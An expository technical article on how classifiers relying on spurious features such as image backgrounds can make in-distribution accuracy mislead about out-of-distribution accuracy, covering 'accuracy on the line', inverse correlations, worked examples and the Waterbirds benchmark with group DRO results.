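# When higher in-distribution accuracy means lower out-of-distribution accuracy: spurious features, model comparisons and checkpoint selection

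## What it means for in-distribution accuracy to predict or mislead

A classifier is a program that assigns one of several labels to an input, such as a photograph. Developers train it on labelled examples and then test it on others that they held back. If the held-back examples come from the same source as the training set, they are in-distribution (ID) data, and the share that the classifier labels correctly is its ID accuracy. In use, a classifier nearly always receives data from a different source, such as photographs from other cameras, tissue slides from another hospital or documents from later years. These data are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the share that it labels correctly is its OOD accuracy.

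OOD accuracy is usually lower than ID accuracy, and a developer can plan for that drop. A change in how the models rank is harder to handle. A developer who picks one of twenty trained models by ID accuracy needs that model to be at or near the top on OOD data too. In many published comparisons it is, but under some shifts the ranking reverses, and the model with the highest ID accuracy is one of the worst on OOD data.

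### A classifier that can use the bird or the background

Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, and 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The bird's shape and plumage are core features, meaning that their relation to the label stays the same when the data distribution shifts. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but predicts it worse, or wrongly, after the shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also calls core features "invariant features", and it calls examples like the 5% of birds in the unusual place "bias-conflicting". These photographs are the only training evidence against relying on the background.

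Suppose one classifier uses only the bird. Some birds are small, blurred or half hidden, so it is right 90% of the time on any background. Another classifier uses only the background and is right 95% of the time on ID data. In a region where each kind of bird is as likely to appear over water as over land, the bird-based classifier still gets 90%, but the background-based classifier gets 50%, which is chance. If the pairing of birds and backgrounds were completely reversed, it would get 5%. These figures are invented for illustration, but Waterbirds, a widely used synthetic benchmark, is built on the same pairing.

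Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model to minimize its average loss on the training examples, where loss is a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure answers. ERM does not distinguish plumage from water, so it tends to produce a model that uses the background if that lowers the average loss. The background helps in this example because the bird alone is sometimes hard to make out. A classifier that could identify every bird would reach 100% accuracy on both ID and OOD data, and the ID ranking would then be correct.

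The background-based classifier averages 95% accuracy on the ID data, but it is always wrong on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. Its worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and spurious attribute) is therefore 0%. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the same situation for image textures, rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb in medical data, and cites work that found reliance on spurious features across many machine learning benchmarks.

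Training passes over the data many times, and each full pass is an epoch. Developers save the state of the model along the way, and each saved state is a checkpoint. At the end, they usually keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out ID data, and they often choose learning rates, other settings and whole training methods the same way. This is called ID validation. Suppose a single run produced three checkpoints: one that uses the bird, one that uses the background, and one that uses the background on a random half of the photographs and the bird on the rest.

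| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ID probit | OOD probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the bird | 90% | 90% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Uses each half the time | 92.5% | 70% | 1.44 | 0.52 |
| Uses the background | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | 0.00 |

ID validation keeps the last row, which gains 5 points on ID data and loses 40 after the shift. (The probit columns belong to the plot described next.)

### One point per model

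To learn whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy in general, researchers compare hundreds or thousands of models, usually with a scatter plot. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) made this plot central to the subject. In the procedure it describes, researchers train many models on the same training distribution, varying the architecture, random seed, optimizer and amount of data. They test every model on the same ID test set and the same OOD test set, then plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. The plotted models are the model population, and any conclusion from the plot is about that population.

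Both axes normally use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy is Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. It is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of a normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 70% has a probit of 0.52 and 95% has a probit of 1.64, so the background-based checkpoint sits at (1.64, 0.00) on the plot. The scale is stretched near 100%, where going from 95% to 99% covers about 0.68 probit units, roughly the same distance as going from 50% to 75%. This fits the common experience that the last few points of accuracy are the hardest to gain. Miller and colleagues adopted the scale because accuracy stops at 0 and 100%, so a trend in raw accuracies can only be straight over a limited range. Their trends were much straighter on the probit scale.

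Pearson's R summarizes the plot in one number. Each model's ID probit is standardized by subtracting the mean over all models and dividing by the standard deviation, and its OOD probit is standardized the same way. R is the average, over all models, of the product of these two values. It is +1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and close to 0 when there is no linear relation. For the three checkpoints in the table, R is −0.98 on the probit scale. On raw accuracies it is exactly −1, because randomly mixing two classifiers gives raw accuracies on the straight line between theirs. Miller and colleagues use the same construction to show that a family of models can depart from a straight probit trend.

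Many papers report R² instead. Squaring removes the sign, so the three checkpoints have an R² of about 0.97, and R² alone doesn't distinguish their trend from a strong rising one. The textbook chapter *Measuring Performance* also warns that R² measures correlation, not accuracy, because predicted and observed values can have a strong linear relationship without falling on the 45-degree line where they agree. Similarly, a high R² on a rising line means that ID accuracy ranks the models well, but every model could still lose 15 points after the shift.

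### Five patterns and what an ID score is worth in each

In a large 2022 study of image models pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another, Wenzel and colleagues found four kinds of plot: a rising line, a vertical line, a flat line and no clear trend. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues interpreted each kind and added a fifth, the falling line, which Wenzel and colleagues had looked for but not found.

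When the line rises, models that score higher on ID data also score higher on OOD data, so choosing the model with the best ID score is sound. Teney and colleagues associate this pattern with mild shifts, such as training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and testing on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set whose makers closely followed the original collection process.

A vertical line appears when models have almost the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues attribute it to underspecification, meaning that several features in the training data are good enough for a high ID score, but only some remain predictive after the shift, and the ID data do not determine which ones a model uses. Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from breast cancer patients in which the classifier must detect tumour, shows this pattern. Its OOD images come from a hospital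 that contributed nothing to the training set. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance on this two-way task, to 95%, so choosing among those models by ID score would be no better than choosing at random.

The flat line is low on the plot because no model does well after the shift, whatever its ID accuracy. This happens, for example, when models learn from infographics and are tested on quick doodles. Choosing a model by ID validation makes no difference in this case, because there is no good model to miss. Teney and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a shift so severe that almost nothing transfers, and suggest that the task needs more built-in knowledge.

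When there is no clear trend between ID and OOD accuracy, models vary in both. Wenzel and colleagues saw this when they trained on wildlife photographs from one camera location and tested on another. Teney and colleagues again suspect underspecification, on a task so difficult that training often stops at solutions with mediocre ID accuracy. ID accuracy is then weak evidence of OOD accuracy, though a very low ID score may still be a reason to discard a model.

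The falling line is the inverse correlation, where models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues attribute this to misspecification, meaning that the training objective conflicts with OOD accuracy. Their example, similar to the bird one, has two object classes whose typical backgrounds swap between the ID and OOD data. A model can use the background to do better on either distribution, but not on both. ID accuracy still predicts OOD accuracy here, but in the opposite direction, so selecting models by ID validation favours those that do worst OOD.

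Real plots can combine these shapes. On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues found that OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so it was highest at an intermediate ID accuracy. A falling line therefore doesn't justify picking the model with the lowest ID accuracy, which may simply be a bad model. Teney and colleagues also order the patterns by the size of the shift, from a rising line for mild shifts, through underspecification and a falling line, to a flat line for severe shifts. They describe this ordering as rather informal, and it is of limited help for a particular dataset because, they conclude, nobody can know in advance where a given task will fall on it.

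### Accuracy on the line

Developers trust ID accuracy mainly because of the rising line, and the main evidence for that line is a 2021 study by Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 test evaluations. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, 1,060 models tested on a later reproduction of the test set gave an R² of 0.995. The R² was 0.996 over 219 models for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 over 162 models for satellite images from later years. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests lay on the same lines as neural networks. Miller and colleagues also tested networks after every epoch on CIFAR-10 and one of its reproductions, and found that longer training moved a network along the line without shifting the line itself (R² of 0.99). On such a shift, the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy also has the best, or very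 nearly the best, OOD accuracy.

OOD accuracy was predictable from ID accuracy but clearly different from it, so the lines do not follow the diagonal. Older theory did not predict this combination, because its guarantees only bound the gap between the two accuracies by some measure of distance between the distributions.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a straight line must appear, and the model also contains a clue to when it will fail. There are two equally common classes, and the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud, with centres at +μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. For a linear classifier with weight vector θ, the probit of the ID accuracy works out to θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖), the distance from a class centre to the decision boundary in standard deviations. The shift replaces μ by αμ + βΔ and σ by γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length one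 and α, β and γ are positive constants. Substituting gives

OOD probit = (α/γ) × ID probit + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

If Δ is independent of θ, then in high dimensions the two are almost perpendicular. The last term shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of dimensions, and all the classifiers end up close to one line with slope α/γ. Both constants are positive, so in this model, with many dimensions, the line cannot slope downward. This result depends on the independence of Δ from θ, which fails in the bird example because the shift changes the background, and training has given weight to the background. In the extreme case, where an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, Miller and colleagues note that the relation between the two accuracies can be highly non-linear.

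"Accuracy on the Line" also reports cases where in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy less well. Camelyon17 showed no precise trend between the two. Adding plain Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images gave an R² of only 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. On photographs from wildlife cameras, R² was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models that were not.

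Miller and colleagues say that if the shifts that matter show a positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, choosing the best model under those shifts reduces to choosing the best model on the ID test set. They don't think the field should work only on ID performance. Teney and colleagues quote a broader claim from Miller and colleagues, that the correlation can simplify development because developers can "focus on a single metric". They object that a single metric is a poor basis for development when it cannot reveal a trade-off, and they recommend tracking performance on several distributions. The objection matters only if higher ID accuracy sometimes accompanies lower OOD accuracy on real data. Teney and colleagues found several such cases but concede that it is difficult to estimate how often they occur.

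A developer who has an ID score and little or no OOD data therefore faces three questions. What must be true of a shift, and of the features in the training data, for OOD accuracy to fall as ID accuracy rises? If this can happen, why have comparisons of hundreds or thousands of models so seldom found it? And which checkpoint should the developer keep when ID validation may favor the wrong one?

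## Working out whether a shift can reverse the ranking of models

In the simplest case, three accuracies decide whether ID accuracy ranks models correctly after a shift: the accuracy of the core feature, the accuracy of the spurious feature on ID data, and its accuracy on OOD data. Take the bird photographs again, with harder pictures this time, so that a classifier using only the bird is right 80% of the time both before and after the shift. The background gives the right label for 95% of the ID photographs. On any given photograph, a model follows the background with probability w and otherwise follows the bird, so w measures how much the model relies on the background. Its ID accuracy is

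0.80 × (1 − w) + 0.95 × w = 0.80 + 0.15w,

which rises with w. OOD accuracy depends on how often the background is still right. It is 0.80 − 0.75w if the background is right 5% of the time, 0.80 − 0.30w if it is right 50% of the time, and 0.80 + 0.05w if it is right 85% of the time.

| w | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, background right 5% | OOD accuracy, background right 50% | OOD accuracy, background right 85% |
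|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 42.5% | 65% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 85% |

In the 5% and 50% columns, the model with the best ID accuracy has the worst OOD accuracy, but in the 85% column the ID and OOD rankings agree.

For the general rule, let c be the accuracy of the core feature, s the accuracy of the spurious feature on ID data and r its accuracy on OOD data. As w grows, ID accuracy changes at the rate s − c and OOD accuracy at the rate r − c, so the models lie on a line with slope (r − c)/(s − c). The slope is negative only when c lies between s and r. For a spurious feature that beats the core feature on ID data, this means that the ranking reverses when the spurious feature drops below the core feature after the shift. (The probit scale bends these lines but cannot change their direction, because the probit always rises with accuracy.)

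In the 85% column, the model that relies entirely on the spurious background loses 10 points of accuracy, but every model with a smaller w does worse on the OOD data, so ID validation still picked the best model. A large drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of a reversal. A background that predicts the label correctly 75% of the time after the shift is still far better than chance, but the ranking reverses because the bird predicts it correctly 80% of the time.

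The condition also depends on how accurate the core feature is, which can change while the data stay the same. Suppose a better architecture raises the accuracy of the bird-based classifier from 80% to 90%, and the background is right 85% of the time after the shift. ID accuracy becomes 0.90 + 0.05w and OOD accuracy 0.90 − 0.05w, so the same shift now reverses a ranking it used to preserve. If the bird-based classifier improves again, to 96%, both accuracies fall as w rises and the ID ranking is correct again. A developer who finds that ID accuracy ranks one generation of models correctly therefore can't assume that it will do so for the next.

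Random mixing is a simplification, because a trained network adds up evidence from both features instead of choosing one at random for each photograph. The sum can be more accurate than either feature alone. Mixing also forces OOD accuracy to change in a straight line with w, so partial reliance on the background can never give higher OOD accuracy than using the better feature alone. A model that gives each feature a weight has neither limitation.

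### A reversal without a flip

When the background is right only 5% of the time, its relation to the label has flipped, but a shift can reverse the ranking of models without such a flip. A small regression problem, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, shows this exactly. Let the target be y = x + e, where x is the core feature and e is the part of the target that x does not determine. x and e are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The spurious feature is z = y + n, a noisy copy of the target whose noise n is independent of x and e and has variance 0.25 on ID data. The risk is the expected squared error, so lower is better.

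A model that uses only x does best by predicting x. Its error is e, so its risk is 1. To see what z adds, consider predictions of the form x + b(z − x), where b is the weight on the spurious feature. Since z − x = e + n, the error is (1 − b)e − bn, and the risk is

(1 − b)² + b² × (variance of n).

On ID data, the risk is smallest at b = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, where it equals 0.04 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2. Adding the spurious feature cuts the ID risk from 1 to 0.2.

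Suppose the shift changes only the variance of the noise. The model keeps the weight of 0.8 that it learned from ID data, so its OOD risk is 0.04 + 0.64v, where v is the new variance. At v = 4 its risk is 2.6, while the model that ignores z has a risk of 1. The model that uses z is the worse of the two whenever v exceeds 1.5.

| Weight b on the spurious feature | ID risk (noise variance 0.25) | OOD risk (noise variance 1) | OOD risk (noise variance 4) |
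|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.60 |

At variance 4, the spurious feature z is still the target plus noise, and its correlation with the target is 0.58, compared with 0.94 on ID data. A model fitted to OOD data would give z a weight of 0.2 and reach a risk of 0.8. So z remains useful after the shift, and the damage comes from the weight learned on ID data, which is four times the best OOD weight.

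The column for variance 1 shows a milder failure. The ID-fitted model still has lower OOD risk than the model that ignores z (0.68 against 1), so ID validation would choose correctly between those two. But the models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 have lower OOD risk than either, and ID validation would not select them because their ID risk is higher than that of the ID-fitted model. In general the best weight is 1/(1 + noise variance), so any increase in the noise lowers it below 0.8 and the ID-best model is no longer the best available, though the loss is small for small increases. Among models whose weights lie between the new optimum and 0.8, the ID ranking is the reverse of the OOD ranking. The ID-best model becomes worse than the model without the spurious feature only when the variance exceeds 1.5.

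The threshold depends on how accurate the spurious feature is in distribution. If its ID noise variance is a, the ID-fitted model becomes worse than the core-only model when the OOD noise variance exceeds 1 + 2a. A nearly perfect spurious feature (a close to 0) gives the lowest threshold, close to 1, which is the risk of the core-only model. This is another form of the mixing condition, because a model that relies entirely on z does worse than the core-only model when the error of z exceeds the error of x.

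A flip does more damage. If z became −y + n after the shift, with the noise variance still 0.25, the ID-fitted model would have a risk of 5.96. Without a flip, the noise variance would have to reach 9.25 to produce the same risk. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar flip in a linear problem where a hidden variable affects both the target and the spurious feature, and the sign of its effect on the spurious feature changes between training and test. The model that ERM fits to both features has a test error about 18 times its training error, and the ratio does not shrink as the training set grows. More ID data would not help in the regression example either, because the weight of 0.8 is already the best one for the ID distribution and more data would only estimate it more precisely.

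Between added noise and a flip lies the case where the spurious feature stops carrying any information about the target beyond what the core feature carries. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns models that predict which algorithm will suit a given problem, splits the squared error after the shift into two parts. Write h for the model's prediction and h̄ for the same prediction averaged over the values of the spurious feature. Then

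error of h = error of h̄ + average of (h − h̄)².

The last term is the variation in the output that the spurious feature causes. It is positive whenever the model relies on that feature, so removing the reliance always lowers the error. Suppose that in the regression example z becomes pure noise with its variance unchanged at 2.25. The risk of the ID-fitted model is then 1.64 + 1.44 = 3.08, where 1.44 is the variation due to z. Averaging out z lowers the risk to 1.64, which is still above the core-only risk of 1 because the model, having had z available in training, put a weight of only 0.2 on x.

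The split is valid only when its condition holds, though. If z is still the target plus noise after the shift, the model with weight 0.2 on z does better than the model with weight 0, so some reliance on z helps. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* acknowledges the same limit in its setting, where the features that change under the shift also carry information that stays valid.

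### Teney and colleagues' theorem

The noise example is a simple case of a theorem by Teney and colleagues, which allows any number of features. The target is a linear combination of the core features plus noise, with the same coefficients before and after the shift. Each spurious feature is the target plus its own noise, multiplied by a scale α that may differ between ID and OOD data. All the noise terms are independent and symmetric, with mean zero, positive variance and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. A developer fits a linear regression to ID data using some of the features, then adds one more spurious feature and refits. By the theorem, the second model has lower ID risk than the first and, if the new feature's α differs enough between ID and OOD data, higher OOD risk.

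The ID half is almost immediate. A regression can ignore an extra feature, so adding one cannot raise the ID risk, and it lowers the risk if the feature's best coefficient is not zero. Assumption 1 of the paper is meant to guarantee this. It requires the selected features to have a non-zero average along each eigenvector of their matrix of average products. Read literally, that would exclude features with mean zero, including x and z above, so it is better to go by the purpose that Teney and colleagues give for the assumption, which is to ensure that no feature's coefficient is always zero.

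For the OOD half, the proof splits the OOD risk of the ID-fitted model into the lowest risk that any linear model with those features could reach on OOD data, and a mismatch cost for using ID weights instead of the best OOD weights. In the regression example at variance 4, adding z lowers the best reachable risk from 1 to 0.8 and raises the mismatch cost from 0 to 1.8. The total goes from 1 to 2.6. The theorem tracks the same two effects with three terms:

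- Q1 is the reduction in the best reachable OOD risk.
- Q2 is the reduction (possibly negative) in the mismatch cost along the directions that the model already had.
- Q3 is the new mismatch cost along the direction that the extra feature adds.

Q3 decides the sign. It is

Q3 = p² × (α²_ID − α²_OOD)² / (λ²_ID × λ_OOD),

where p measures how strongly the features and the target are linked along the new direction on OOD data, and λ_ID and λ_OOD are the eigenvalues for that direction, which measure how widely the features spread along it. The OOD risk rises if Q3 exceeds the absolute value of Q1 + Q2. Because Q3 contains the change in the noise scale of the new feature, a feature that is unstable enough will always meet the condition.

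The theorem's displayed formulas need correcting before use. In both the preprint and the NeurIPS version, each line sets the new risk minus the old equal to the old risk minus the new, which has the opposite sign. The middle expression in the OOD line also uses weights fitted to OOD data, whereas the proof uses weights fitted to ID data. The change in OOD risk that follows from the proof is Q3 − (Q1 + Q2), not Q1 + Q2 + Q3 as printed. The conclusion still holds, because both expressions are positive when Q3 is larger than the absolute value of Q1 + Q2.

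Another step is only approximate. Teney and colleagues take from *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), by Zhou, Lin and colleagues, the claim that each eigenvalue changes by exactly the change in α² for its feature. That holds for uncorrelated features, but spurious features that each contain the target are correlated with one another and with the core features. In the regression example, raising the noise variance from 0.25 to 4 should therefore change one eigenvalue by 3.75 and leave the other unchanged, but they change by 3.39 and 0.36. The formula is exact when z is the only feature in the model. Compared with a model that always predicts zero, Q1 is then 0.67, Q2 is 0 and Q3 is 1.85, and the OOD risk rises from 2 to 3.19 when z is added. For larger sets of features, the theorem is best read as a claim about direction, that enough instability in one added feature outweighs whatever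 the feature still contributes.

Teney and colleagues call the theoretical possibility of an inverse correlation "quite obvious" and treat their observations on real data as the main contribution.

### When a shift exposes reliance on spurious features

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for one added feature to hurt. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. They show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not hurt models that rely on spurious features, whereas Teney and colleagues use the word for a training objective.

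Salaudeen's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper on the same question, states a condition of this kind in words. The correlation between the non-causal features and the label must either reverse after the shift or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio. The flipped background is an example of reversal, and the noisier copy of the target is an example of a reduced ratio. The size of the reduction matters, since a small one did little harm in that example.

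A two-feature version of the Gaussian model from Miller and colleagues shows how both parts of this condition arise for classification, and how much reduction is sufficient. Let the bird and the background each supply a score that is positive on average for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The bird score has class averages of ±0.84 and the background score ±1.64, so that each alone gives the familiar 80% and 95%. The errors of the two scores are independent. A classifier adds the bird score to b times the background score and answers "waterbird" if the sum is positive. Its ID probit is

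(0.84 + 1.64b) / √(1 + b²),

which is highest at b = 1.95, where ID accuracy is 96.8%. That is better than either feature alone, which random mixing could never achieve. After the shift, the average background score falls from 1.64 to some value t, and t takes the place of 1.64 in the formula.

| Weight b on the background | ID accuracy | OOD, background alone 85% | OOD, background alone 70% | OOD, background alone 50% | OOD, background alone 5% |
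|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.62 | 94.3% | 89.7% | 83.9% | 76.2% | 43.8% |
| 1.95 | 96.8% | 90.4% | 80.2% | 64.9% | 14.0% |

If the background alone is 85% accurate after the shift, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy to a peak of about 90.9% at b ≈ 1.23, then slips to 90.4% at b = 1.95, where ID accuracy is highest. At 70%, the peak comes earlier, at b = 0.62, and the classifier with the best ID accuracy does hardly better than one that ignores the background. At 50% or 5%, OOD accuracy falls throughout as ID accuracy rises. In the mixing example, the break-even point was 80%, the accuracy of the bird alone. Here the classifier combines evidence from the bird and the background, so the background's accuracy has to fall to just under 70% before the ID-best classifier is worse than the bird alone. If the background score becomes noisier instead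 of moving towards zero, the break-even point is about 75%. No single signal-to-noise ratio is therefore sufficient in every case, because the form of the shift matters as well as its size.

The same formulas show why the usual line goes away. Subtracting one probit from the other gives

OOD probit = ID probit − (1.64 − t) × b/√(1 + b²).

The fraction b/√(1 + b²) runs from 0 for a classifier that ignores the background to nearly 1 for one that relies almost entirely on it. If the fraction were the same for every model in the population, every model would lose the same number of probit units under the shift, and all the points would fall on a line parallel to the diagonal. The points also stay near a line if t is close to 1.64, since the penalty is then small for every model. But when the shift is large and the models differ in their reliance on the background, the penalty varies, and it is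 largest for the models that gained ID accuracy by using the background. In the model of Miller and colleagues, the corresponding term is nearly zero because the shift is independent of the classifier's weights.

The absence of accuracy on the line doesn't imply an inverse correlation. Salaudeen shows that benchmarks with a reversal lack a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but the models could still form a falling line, a curve like the one in the 70% column, or a cloud with no trend. A developer who learns that a shift meets the conditions can stop trusting the ID ranking, but can't conclude that the reverse ranking is right.

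The same result means that a rising line doesn't rule out heavy reliance on the background. The shift may be too mild to penalize models that rely on it, as in the 85% column of the mixing example, and a later shift could do so. For this reason, Salaudeen and colleagues object to using benchmarks with accuracy on the line to test robustness to spurious features, and their audit finds that most leading benchmarks still have this pattern. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Salaudeen also criticizes a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

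### What the derivations leave open

All of these results concern models that could exist. We can choose w freely in the mixing example and b in the Gaussian table, but a developer has only the models that training produced. Teney and colleagues make this point in reply to reviewers who asked why they had not studied methods designed to improve OOD accuracy. They say that whether predictors with an inverse correlation exist depends mainly on the data and on the hypothesis space (the set of functions that the model can represent), and much less on the learning method. They also defend the restriction to linear models, arguing that finding the phenomenon in such a simple class is more informative than finding it in networks, where anyone would expect complicated behavior. That is a good argument that such predictors can exist, but it gives no estimate of how much weight a deep network will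 put on a background, or when in training it will do so.

The derivations also assume that models differ only in how much they rely on the spurious feature, but real models differ in how well they use the core feature too. Suppose two models follow the background on 20% of photographs, and after the shift the background is right half the time. If one model is right 65% of the time when it uses the bird and the other 90%, their ID accuracies are 71% and 91%, and their OOD accuracies are 62% and 82%. The model with higher ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy, even though the shift meets the condition for a reversal. That condition applies when models gain ID accuracy by relying more on the background. A model that gains it by recognizing birds better improves on both distributions, so the direction of the trend across a population depends on which kind of gain varies more among its models.

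Teney and colleagues prove their theorem for squared error in regression and state that the results also hold for classification. The Gaussian table supports this for two features, but a rise in OOD risk doesn't by itself imply a fall in OOD accuracy. For example, if the correct label is +1 and the classifier uses the sign of its output, an output of 3 has a squared error of 4 but is still classified correctly.

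Applying the condition to a real task requires three accuracies, some of which are hard to measure. The ID accuracy of the background can be estimated by training a classifier on photographs with the birds cut out. The accuracy of the core feature alone is harder to measure, because it requires a classifier that is known to use nothing else. The accuracy of the background after the shift requires OOD data or a guess. A rough guess is sometimes enough. If the bird alone gives about 80% and nobody can think of a plausible deployment in which the background would predict the label correctly less than 85% of the time, this background will not reverse the ranking. But a network may use dozens of features, some of which stay above the threshold while others fall below it, and a developer who has considered the background may overlook other features, such as those that come from the camera.

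Researchers can avoid most of this guesswork by constructing the data themselves. If they paste the birds onto the backgrounds, they know s and r exactly and can measure how trained networks use them.

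## Testing on data built with a spurious background or colour

Researchers build data with a known spurious feature by adding something that has no real connection with the label, such as a background, a colour or a word, to ordinary labelled examples. They choose how often the added feature agrees with the label before and after the shift. They can also measure how accurately the core feature predicts the label by training the same network on examples without the added feature.

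### How Waterbirds is made

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting each bird out of its photograph in a collection of 200 bird species and pasting it onto a scene from a collection of places. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

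The training split has 4,795 photographs, in which 95% of the waterbirds are shown against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The smallest group, waterbirds against land, has 56 photographs.

| Group | Background matches the bird | Training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | yes | about 3,490 |
| Waterbirds on water | yes | about 1,060 |
| Landbirds on water | no | about 180 |
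| Waterbirds on land | no | 56 |

The validation split has 1,199 photographs and the test split 5,794, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In both, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class over water and half over land, because at the training proportions the rare groups would be too small to measure accurately. The original test split therefore has no correlation between birds and backgrounds, and predicting the class from the background is correct 50% of the time, although Teney and colleagues describe the correlation as reversed.

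The difference changes how steeply OOD accuracy should fall. In the earlier mixing example, the bird alone is right 80% of the time, and the background is right 95% of the time on ID data. If the background is right 50% of the time after the shift, as on the real test split, the slope is −2, so each point of ID accuracy gained from the background lowers OOD accuracy by 2 points. With a truly reversed test split, where the background is right 5% of the time, the slope would be −5. Both slopes are negative, so the condition for a reversal holds either way.

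Accuracy on the balanced Waterbirds validation split is not an ID score, because the split already contains the shift. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a typical application would have a validation set drawn from the skewed training data. To get an ID score, they average accuracy over the four test groups, weighting each group by its share of the training data.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can disagree

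Most work on Waterbirds reports worst-group accuracy as the OOD score. This choice can determine whether ID and OOD performance appear to rise together or move in opposite directions. Comparing two invented models shows why. In this comparison, a photograph is matched if its background agrees with the bird.

| | Matched | Mismatched | ID average (95% matched) | Balanced average (50% matched) | Reversed average (5% matched) | Worst group |
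|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Model B | 92% | 72% | 91% | 82% | 73% | 72% |

Model B recognizes birds better than model A but also relies somewhat on the background. It has higher ID accuracy and higher average accuracy on a balanced test split like the one in Waterbirds, but lower worst-group accuracy.

Assume that both matched groups have the same accuracy, and so do both mismatched groups. Suppose that, from one model to another, accuracy rises by g points on matched photographs and falls by d points on mismatched ones. ID accuracy rises if d is less than 19g, because matched photographs outnumber mismatched ones 19 to 1. The balanced average falls only if d is greater than g, and the reversed average falls if d is greater than g/19. Worst-group accuracy falls if d is greater than zero, provided that the mismatched photographs were already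 harder. A model that gains 5 points on matched photographs and loses 3 on mismatched ones therefore has a higher balanced average but lower worst-group accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy thus behaves much like average accuracy on a reversed test split. In the example with 80% accuracy from the bird alone, the slope of worst-group accuracy against ID accuracy is −0.80/0.15, or about −5.3, close to the −5 of a reversed split. Teney and colleagues wrongly describe the split as reversed, but this has little effect on their plot because they plot worst-group accuracy. The error would matter if they had plotted average accuracy.

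The same point applies to benchmark audits like the one by Salaudeen and colleagues. A finding that a dataset like Waterbirds shows accuracy on the line is informative only if the OOD metric is stated, since the same models can form a rising line in average accuracy and a falling one in worst-group accuracy, and both plots are correct. A developer who expects a new region with an even mix of backgrounds should look at the balanced average. One who can't predict the mix, or who must serve every group well, should look at worst-group accuracy.

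A low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds can't be attributed to the background alone. The training set has more than three landbirds for every waterbird, so a network that favours the more common class does badly on waterbirds whatever the background. Waterbirds on land are affected by both this imbalance and the misleading background.

### What trained networks do on Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds. They compared ERM with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the highest loss of any group instead of the average loss and needs a group label for every training photograph. In separate runs, they trained each method to convergence (300 epochs), with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and for a single epoch. They also tried a version of group DRO that makes an extra allowance for small groups.

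| Training | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, to convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| ERM, strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| ERM, one epoch | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, one epoch | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and small-group allowance | 93.7% | 90.5% |

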